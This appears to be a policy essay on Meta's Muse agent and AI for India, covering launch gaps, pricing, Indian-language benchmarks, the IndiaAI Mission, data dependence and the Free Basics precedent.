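Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) states that Meta built the agent "for billions of people worldwide". Making the agent work well in India would take more than translating it into Hindi. The only payment services the document names are Link, from the American company Stripe, and Shop Pay, and it does not mention India's UPI system. Indian rules also require a second check for most online card payments, such as a code sent to the buyer's phone, so step 5 would probably need more help from a user in Patna than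 from one in Chicago.

The announcement lists no supported languages. Meta promised not to use conversations with Muse in its advertising systems, and to let users opt out of having their interactions used to train its models.

| Date in 2026 | Where Meta launched Muse |
|---|---|
| 8 September | United States |
| 18 September | Canada |
| By 10 November | Japan and Singapore |
| By 24 November | United Kingdom |
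| 7 December | European Union |

Manga (2026) reported the British launch in *Could Meta Muse change How You Use AI?*. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the European launch with examples chosen for the region, including a ski weekend in the French Alps and handmade gifts from Berlin.

Kapoor (2026), in *Meta Muse not available in India*, reported on 8 October that some users in India saw an icon for the Muse agent when they shared something on Instagram. If they tapped "Get app", they saw a message that the service was not available in their country. By November Indians could join a waitlist, and Meta had said that Muse would reach its Ray-Ban glasses in India "in the coming months". Muse does not appear to have launched in India by 7 December.

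Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* cites a finding by The Hindu that some Indians had signed up anyway through a VPN, which makes a phone appear to be in another country, and kept their access after switching it off. They risked suspension of the Meta account linked to the agent, because Meta's terms require users to be physically in a supported country. Suspension would be a serious loss for someone who runs a shop through WhatsApp or Facebook.

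### Reported prices in India

The Hindu also found rupee prices for two paid plans, ₹1,799 a month for Power and ₹8,999 for Max. Meta has not confirmed these prices. American users pay $20 and $100, which one outlet converted to about ₹1,900 and ₹9,500. The Indian prices would be roughly 5% lower.

A 5% discount does little to adjust for income. For someone in India who earns ₹15,000 a month, the Power plan would cost 12% of their pay and Max would cost 60%. An American who earns $4,000 a month spends 0.5% of it on Power. At that share of income, the person in India would pay ₹75 a month.

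Meta already sells other subscriptions in India at about that price, including WhatsApp Plus at ₹79 a month and Instagram Plus at ₹99 (Kanchwala, *Meta One Subscription Bundle For Facebook, Instagram & WhatsApp Launched In India*). Those plans add features to an app and cost Meta little per user, but an agent uses computing power every time it works, which costs about the same wherever the user lives. The reported Power plan allows 500 million tokens a week, so a heavy user could cost Meta far more than ₹75.

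Most Indians would therefore depend on the free version, which Meta describes as enough for most of what people need. Its limits will matter more to them than the price of either plan. A student in Patna could find it useful if it can book a train and fill in one government form a week, but if it stops halfway through the form, it will mainly serve to promote the Power plan.

### Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia

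India's wait is typical of the Global South. On 10 November Muse was available in four countries, all of them rich. Singapore was the only one in South-East Asia, and Muse was not available in Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria, Kenya, Indonesia or the Philippines. The later launches, in Britain and the European Union, were also outside the Global South. The absence of Mexico and the Philippines is the most surprising, because they were the two countries where Meta said in January that its business agents were doing well.

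Language only partly explains the launch order. Spanish and Portuguese would cover most of Latin America, and the European launch already gives Meta a reason to support both. Filipinos and Nigerians commonly use English online. Payment systems, privacy law and the cost of free users are more likely reasons to start with rich countries, though Meta has not explained its choice.

In much of Africa, language would be an obstacle. Meta's dubbing tool, which indicates the languages the company has invested in, covers Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese but no language native to sub-Saharan Africa. Developers can download Meta's speech recognition models and Muse Glimmer, so a Hausa speaker in Kano can benefit from both. For countries where Meta launches products late, its open-weight releases are so far the more dependable way to get its newer technology.

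### Tests of Indian languages and culture

OpenAI published the best-known test of Indian knowledge, IndQA, in November 2025. It has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, on ten subjects such as food, law, literature, religion and everyday life. For OpenAI, 261 Indian experts wrote the questions in their own languages instead of translating them from English. Each question comes with an English translation, an ideal answer and a list of criteria worth different numbers of points.

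Suppose a model is asked in Tamil why families let the milk boil over at Pongal, the harvest festival. The criteria might give 5 points for explaining that the overflow stands for abundance, 3 for mentioning that people are thanking the sun, and 2 for naming the month. An answer that covers the first two scores 8 out of 10, or 80%. A model grades the answers, which makes the test easy to repeat but adds a possible source of error.

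GPT-5 scored about 35%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 34% and xAI's Grok 4 about 28%. All three models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better. The scores are low partly because OpenAI kept only questions that most of its own strongest models had failed to answer acceptably. This selection also makes the comparison unfair to OpenAI, since nobody removed the questions that Gemini or Grok found easy.

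MILU, a 2024 test by researchers at AI4Bharat, consists of multiple-choice questions in 11 Indian languages, many taken from regional and state examinations. GPT-4o got more than 70% right, compared with the roughly 25% that guessing would get on questions with four options. Models did worse on law, governance and the arts than on science and mathematics, which are much the same everywhere.

Meta's Muse models appear to have no public scores on either test. Muse Spark's health results and Muse Glimmer's coding results can't substitute for them. Muse Ember scored low on general facts, which is a reason to expect it to do poorly on facts about India too.

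IndQA would be especially informative about Meta's models because it includes English translations. If Muse Spark answered the Pongal question correctly in English but not in Tamil, Meta would need to improve the model's Tamil. If it failed in both languages, the model would lack the fact, and better Tamil would not help.

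## The argument that AI should be designed for local needs

Wang did not present his case for local design as a formal argument. Put in order, the remarks near the end of his speech and his defence of Meta's motives come to this:

1. Societies have different needs.
2. A single uniform product meets those needs badly.
3. Meeting them takes talent, energy, data and computing power.
4. Governments and companies must supply these four things together, without inconsistent regulation.
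5. Governments can trust Meta as a partner, because people would stop using its AI if it acted irresponsibly.

The conclusion is that governments should work with Meta to build AI that suits their citizens. But only the fifth premise is about Meta. The first four would equally support working with OpenAI or an Indian start-up, and the fifth, if true, shows that Meta is an acceptable partner, but not that it is the best one. Someone who accepts all five premises would still need a comparison with the alternatives, which Wang did not offer.

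### Different needs and a single product

Suppose a farmer asks an AI how much fertiliser to spread on two bighas of rice. In West Bengal a bigha is about a third of an acre, while in much of Bihar it is about five-eighths. An assistant that uses the Bihar figure for a farmer in West Bengal will recommend almost twice the right amount.

These two states are neighbours, which points to a weakness in the first premise. India is too large to count as "local", and the Global South is far larger. Many needs are also the same everywhere. For example, students in Patna and Ohio want similar help with quadratic equations. The premise is true if it means only that some important needs differ from place to place, but that is no reason to build a separate model for each country. Developers have to find out task by task which differences matter.

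The main objection to the second premise is that general models keep improving at local tasks. In the August test on Indian phone calls, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a general model, made fewer errors on average than AI4Bharat's specialised IndicConformer, though more than Sarvam's Saaras v3. If this improvement continues, a uniform product could meet most language needs well.

Some features, however, are hard to add to a finished model. For example, developers choose a model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, before they train the model. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that Sarvam's tokenizer uses fewer tokens per word in Indian languages than the tokenizers of other open models, with the largest savings in languages such as Odia and Santali. At the same price per token, using fewer tokens makes a local model cheaper to use.

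BharatGen is a publicly funded group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Its paper *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) argues more broadly that developers should build linguistic diversity into a model's first stage of training instead of adding it afterwards. PARAM-1 itself shows how hard that is. Its developers set aside a quarter of the training text for Indian languages but included only Hindi, which is not the mother tongue of most Indians.

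Adding local facts to an AI service takes much less work than building a new model. A developer can give a general model a table of bigha sizes and have it ask which district the farmer lives in. Someone still has to know that the unit varies, find the right figures and check the answers with farmers. Better general models therefore reduce the need for locally built models more than the need for locally designed services.

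### Talent, energy, data and computing power

Wang's four building blocks closely match how the Indian government describes its own policy. The table uses figures from *Democratising AI in India* (2026), which the government's Press Information Bureau published nine days before the speech.

| Building block | What India had | A limit |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | Over 6 million people working in technology and AI | Just over 200 students had received AI fellowships by July 2025, against a planned 13,500 |
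| Energy | Half of electricity capacity from non-fossil sources | Only 3% of the world's data-centre capacity |
| Data | 7,541 datasets on AIKosh | 26,000 AIKosh downloads by December 2025 |
| Computing power | Over 38,000 GPUs for shared use | Imported chips |

The IndiaAI Mission is a five-year government programme with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.15 billion at ₹90 to the dollar). It offers start-ups and researchers GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, for ₹65 an hour, roughly a third of the average world price. Meta paid about 12 times the programme's total budget for its 49% stake in Scale AI.

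India's developers may not be short of computing power. In October, a senior official said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government was preparing to let the companies that own the chips rent them to customers abroad. By August it had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is enough to run 38,000 GPUs for only ten days, though the total may leave out chips reserved for companies building large models.

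Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that public money should go to data in Indian languages instead of computing power. More than 40% of the programme's budget goes to computing power, which gets cheaper every year without India's help, while nobody else has a strong reason to record and transcribe India's smaller languages. The speech recognition results support this, because Sarvam and AI4Bharat do best against much richer companies in that field, where Indian recordings matter most.

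Data can't entirely replace computing power, because a company training a large model needs thousands of chips at once. But many useful projects need far fewer. The Ashoka researchers, for example, adapted SAM 3 with four rented gaming cards.

Wang's list also leaves out distribution. Sarvam has to persuade people to install an app to use its assistant, Indus, while Meta can put its assistant in front of half a billion Indians a day. Even if a government supplied all four building blocks to local developers, most people might still use Meta AI because it is already in WhatsApp.

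### Partnership with Meta or Indian-built models

The fourth premise requires governments and companies to cooperate, but the companies don't have to be foreign. India is already paying domestic developers to build models.

| Model | Parameters | Public support | April 2026 Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 106 billion | ₹98.68 crore for Sarvam's project | 18 |
| Sarvam 30B | 32 billion | Part of the same project | 12 |
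| BharatGen Param2 | 17 billion | ₹988 crore for BharatGen's programme | Not in the comparison |

The scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). Muse Spark scored 52 in the same month. Sarvam 105B also trailed free models of similar size, which are a fairer comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, scored 33. Sarvam's models were especially weak on a test that penalises wrong answers, because they tended to give wrong answers rather than none. That is a serious fault in a model that might advise farmers or patients.

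Sarvam AI's own results look much better. In its test of Indian languages, which includes text in Latin letters as well as Indian scripts, Sarvam 105B beat rival models in an average of 90% of comparisons. But Sarvam wrote the 110 questions in English and then translated them, and more than half cover science, mathematics or coding. A Google model judged the answers. The result is evidence that the model writes Indian languages well, but only weak evidence of what it knows about India.

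These models were cheap by industry standards. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* puts the cost of Sarvam's project at ₹246.71 crore (about $27 million). The company received 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for the project, and the subsidy in the table is 40% of the project's cost. Accounts of the general rule differ. Outlook Business also quotes a person familiar with the scheme who said the government covers all the computing costs of companies building foundation models, while another Press Information Bureau document gives a limit of 25%.

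Taxpayers may get back some of the subsidy of about $11 million. The government was set to take 1–2% of Sarvam in return for its support, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. Investors valued the company at $1.5 billion in June, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026), so the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million on paper.

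BharatGen received far more, ₹988 crore ($112 million), which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build* describes as the programme's largest grant. At the summit where Wang spoke, the group presented Param2, which is built on Nvidia software, according to ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026). Even a publicly funded Indian model therefore relies on American technology. The chips are also foreign. India's IT ministry acknowledged in March that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*.

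A government office that wants the most capable free model today would not choose Sarvam's. The case for paying for it anyway is that India now has people who can train a large model from scratch, and anyone can download and adapt both of the models Sarvam released. The company's previous model, adapted from one by the French company Mistral, scored 8. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Sarvam plans a model with over a trillion parameters at a fifth of its global rivals' prices. Whether the early spending was worthwhile depends heavily on how good that model is.

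In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan object more to the government's approach than to Sarvam. They argue that India should judge its policy by the breadth of the industry it creates, including companies that run models and build applications, rather than by how many companies it selects or chips it hands out.

Public computing power can also be used to adapt Meta's open-weight models. At the programme's ₹65 an hour, a day of low-rank adaptation of Muse Glimmer on one H100 would cost ₹1,560, about a quarter of the cost at $3 an hour. An Indian university could therefore adapt Meta's model on the government's chips without Meta's help and without waiting for an Indian model. This depends on Meta continuing to release good open-weight models, and in April it kept Muse Spark closed.

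### Inconsistent regulation

Wang wanted AI designed for each society but warned against "patchworks of inconsistent regulations". People Matters' *Locally designed AI key to inclusive growth, says Meta AI chief* reports both points without noting the tension between them. Societies with different needs may also need different rules. A country where many people can't read a consent form has reason to regulate voice assistants differently from one where almost everyone can.

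Michael Kratsios, the most senior American official at the summit, said AI governance "must be local", according to *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*. He was arguing against heavy oversight, but his reasoning also supports strict rules where people want them.

Wang's complaint is stronger when it concerns conflicting rules for the same product in one country. If three Indian regulators each demanded a different safety test for a health chatbot, Meta could pay for all three, while a start-up in Pune might give up. Rules that are consistent in this sense can still be strict, and can even ban a product outright.

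Wang's wish for the public and private sectors to be "on the same side" is harder to accept. A government that cooperates with Meta on datasets may still need to act against it, as India's competition authority did when it fined the company over WhatsApp's privacy policy. Taking such action may be more difficult for a ministry that relies on Meta for an important service.

### Dependence and the export of data

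Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, warned in November that India could become a "digital colony". He said India once exported cotton and imported cloth, and is now "exporting data and importing intelligence". Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports his argument that foreign companies use Indians' questions to improve their models, and the better models attract more Indian users.

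The comparison is imperfect because data can be copied. A bale of cotton sent to Manchester was no longer available to an Indian mill, but an Indian farmer who asks ChatGPT a question can ask Indus the same one. But only OpenAI has the record of the ChatGPT conversation, so the company with the most users learns the most about what Indians want. Raghavan also has a commercial reason to make the argument, because he sells a competing product.

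Scholars elsewhere in the Global South who aren't selling an alternative have made similar arguments. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued that AI developed in the West is poorly suited to African problems, holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software. According to Singh et al. in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, the Delhi summit gave priority to questions including who controls the resources AI depends on, whereas earlier meetings had focused on safety.

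Dependence on a provider and extraction of data are separate problems. A hospital that runs Muse Glimmer on its own machines sends Meta no data, but it still relies on Meta for a better version. A clinic that uses a closed Indian service keeps its data in the country, but the company can raise its prices or shut the service down. Critics who want data to stay in India therefore need different remedies from critics who want control over the technology.

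Sarvam's own business illustrates the difference. In the week of Raghavan's warning, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs AI models for other companies on GPUs in India, so customers' data can stay in the country. *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) lists eight models on the service, of which six are Chinese and one is Sarvam's.

The choice angered many people because, in the words of Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026), Sarvam was the "poster child" for AI suited to India's languages and cultures. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) says the dispute is about government support as well as sovereignty. Bordoloi worried that public money was subsidising chips that mainly run Chinese models. The government denied that Sarvam had misused its support, and Sarvam said it had bought the platform's GPUs with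 private investment, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

Bordoloi nevertheless defends the service. He argues that Sarvam can use cheap, capable foreign models to earn the money it needs to keep doing research, and that India has no need to copy OpenAI or DeepSeek. During the rise of the internet, India built a large industry on top of the computer and the network without reinventing either.

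The same reasoning supports using Meta's products. Three months after the summit, Meta AI offered Indians free spoken replies in Hindi and Bengali, at no cost to the government. Waiting for an Indian equivalent would have left people without the assistant in the meantime. The benefit is easiest to accept where users can switch without difficulty. A student who uses Meta AI for homework can change assistants tomorrow, but a state health service that builds its appointment system around one company's agent may need years to switch.

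### "Take us at our incentives"

Wang expected his audience to doubt that Meta would act responsibly. He said they did not have to take the company at its word, but could "take us at our incentives". A personal AI will know its users intimately, so people won't "hire" Meta for the job if it behaves badly. The company would lose customers and public trust, and fall behind its competitors. This incentive works only if users can tell when they should leave and are able to do so.

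Today, anyone can easily ignore the button for Meta's assistant in WhatsApp and open ChatGPT instead, but leaving WhatsApp itself is much harder. Suppose a woman in Jaipur moves to Signal, another free messaging app, and only 20 of her 200 contacts use it. She can't message the other 180 there unless they move too, and each of them has the same problem with their own contacts. Her children's school and the shop where she orders groceries may also use only WhatsApp.

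The two cases become harder to separate as Meta builds its AI into WhatsApp. Someone who dislikes how Meta handles AI conversations can stop using the assistant, but she has less choice if her bank, doctor and grocer all answer through Meta's business agent. Meta has also barred rival general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's business platform, although regulators in several places have challenged this.

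A personal AI could also become harder to leave the better it works. After two years it might have stored a user's medical history, family birthdays and favourite train seats, none of which a competitor's product would have. Wang treats intimacy as a reason for Meta to behave well, but it also makes it harder for users to punish Meta if it doesn't. A rule that let people take their AI's memory to another company would make his argument much stronger.

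Users also can't react to harm they don't notice.

| Harm | Would the user notice? | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's agent quotes the wrong price | Usually, when paying | The shop |
| A dub changes a doctor's advice | Rarely | Someone fluent in both languages |
| An assistant gives plausible but wrong medical advice | Perhaps only after falling ill | Doctors who check a sample of answers |
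| Speech recognition works worse in Maithili than in Hindi | Not the difference between languages | Independent testers |
| A company uses conversations in ways it promised not to | No | A regulator with access to company records |

Wang's incentives work well against the first harm and hardly at all against the last. They are also weak when the person harmed is not the user. If a landlord's AI wrongly describes a tenant as unreliable, the landlord may still be satisfied with the product.

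Wang listed safeguards that could fill some of these gaps. According to dig.watch's transcript, he said Meta publishes evaluation benchmarks and data, as well as model cards, which describe a model's intended use and test results. Before a release, Meta assesses risks, runs large-scale tests, has people attack the model to find its faults (red teaming) and fine-tunes it to correct them. After release, it monitors overall trends in how people use AI in its apps.

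Testing before release can catch harms that users would miss, such as bad medical advice, but only in the languages and situations Meta tests. Meta has published no Indian-language scores for its Muse models. Monitoring could reveal that users in one state often repeat their questions, a sign of poor answers, but only Meta sees those figures. Anyone can read a model card, but few people use one to choose a messaging app. The main readers are journalists, researchers and rival companies, whose criticism can damage Meta's reputation.

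All these safeguards depend on Meta choosing to keep them. Wang presented them as results of Meta's incentives, so they aren't independent evidence that those incentives are strong enough. Outside tests can provide that evidence. The benchmark of Indian phone calls gave developers a reason to choose another company's speech recognition over Meta's, which is how Wang says competition should work.

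### Free Basics as a test case

India has already refused one free service from Meta, Wang's company. In 2013 Meta, then called Facebook, and six other companies founded Internet.org to bring affordable internet services to poorer countries. Its app, renamed Free Basics in 2015, let customers of partner mobile operators use a limited set of websites and services without paying for data. Customers paid the usual data charges for everything else.

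Supporters of such offers said people who had never been online would discover the internet's benefits and later pay for full access. Opponents, including the Save the Internet campaign founded by the journalist Nikhil Pahwa, said Free Basics limited competition and broke net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all content equally.

On 8 February 2016 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) banned mobile and internet providers from charging different prices for data depending on its content. The rule does not name Free Basics, but Mandhani (2016), in *TRAI favors Net Neutrality, releases regulations against discriminatory tariffs*, called it "a big blow" to the service. TRAI's *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* (2016) gives several reasons:

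- Most Indians were not yet online, so providers would shape what new users knew of the internet.
- People who could not afford data would still be unable to afford it after trying the free sites.
- Large companies would find it easier than small ones to join such schemes, which would harm competition.
- Better disclosure would not be enough, because people can judge internet access only after using it and may not understand the information they receive.

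TRAI also considered judging each offer separately. It decided this would create uncertainty and favour companies with money for legal disputes, so it chose one clear rule. Wang also asked for consistency, but TRAI's rule stopped his company's product.

The regulator still let providers give away a limited amount of data if customers could use it on any website. In September 2016 the Indian operator Reliance Jio launched with several months of free data for the whole internet, and India's data prices soon became some of the lowest in the world. The ban did not cause this, since Jio had been building its network for years. But hundreds of millions of Indians came online without Free Basics, which weakens the claim that refusing a foreign company's free service leaves poor people with no internet access. Countries without a company like Jio may have had more to lose by refusing. Internet.org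 had 100 million users worldwide by 2018.

The comparison with Meta's AI is strongest on competition. Meta AI is free, reaches people through an app they already use, and has an advantage over smaller rivals unrelated to quality. TRAI was particularly concerned about providers that both control access to a market and compete in it, as Meta does on WhatsApp.

The comparison with Free Basics is weaker on access. A Free Basics user without money for data could not visit other websites, while someone with enough data to use Meta AI can usually open another assistant too. TRAI also based its rule on telecom licences that require equal access to online content, and WhatsApp has no such licence. Meta's open-weight models are almost the opposite of Free Basics, because developers can build on them without asking Meta to approve their service.

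In one respect, TRAI's concern about shaping users' knowledge applies more strongly to AI assistants than to Free Basics. Free Basics users could see from the list of free websites that a newspaper was missing. An assistant combines its sources into one answer, so a first-time user who asks about a new farm law can't see which views it left out.

TRAI's exception for free data suggests a way to help people who can't pay and still avoid favoring one company. A government or charity could offer a free monthly allowance of AI use that works with any assistant, including Meta's.
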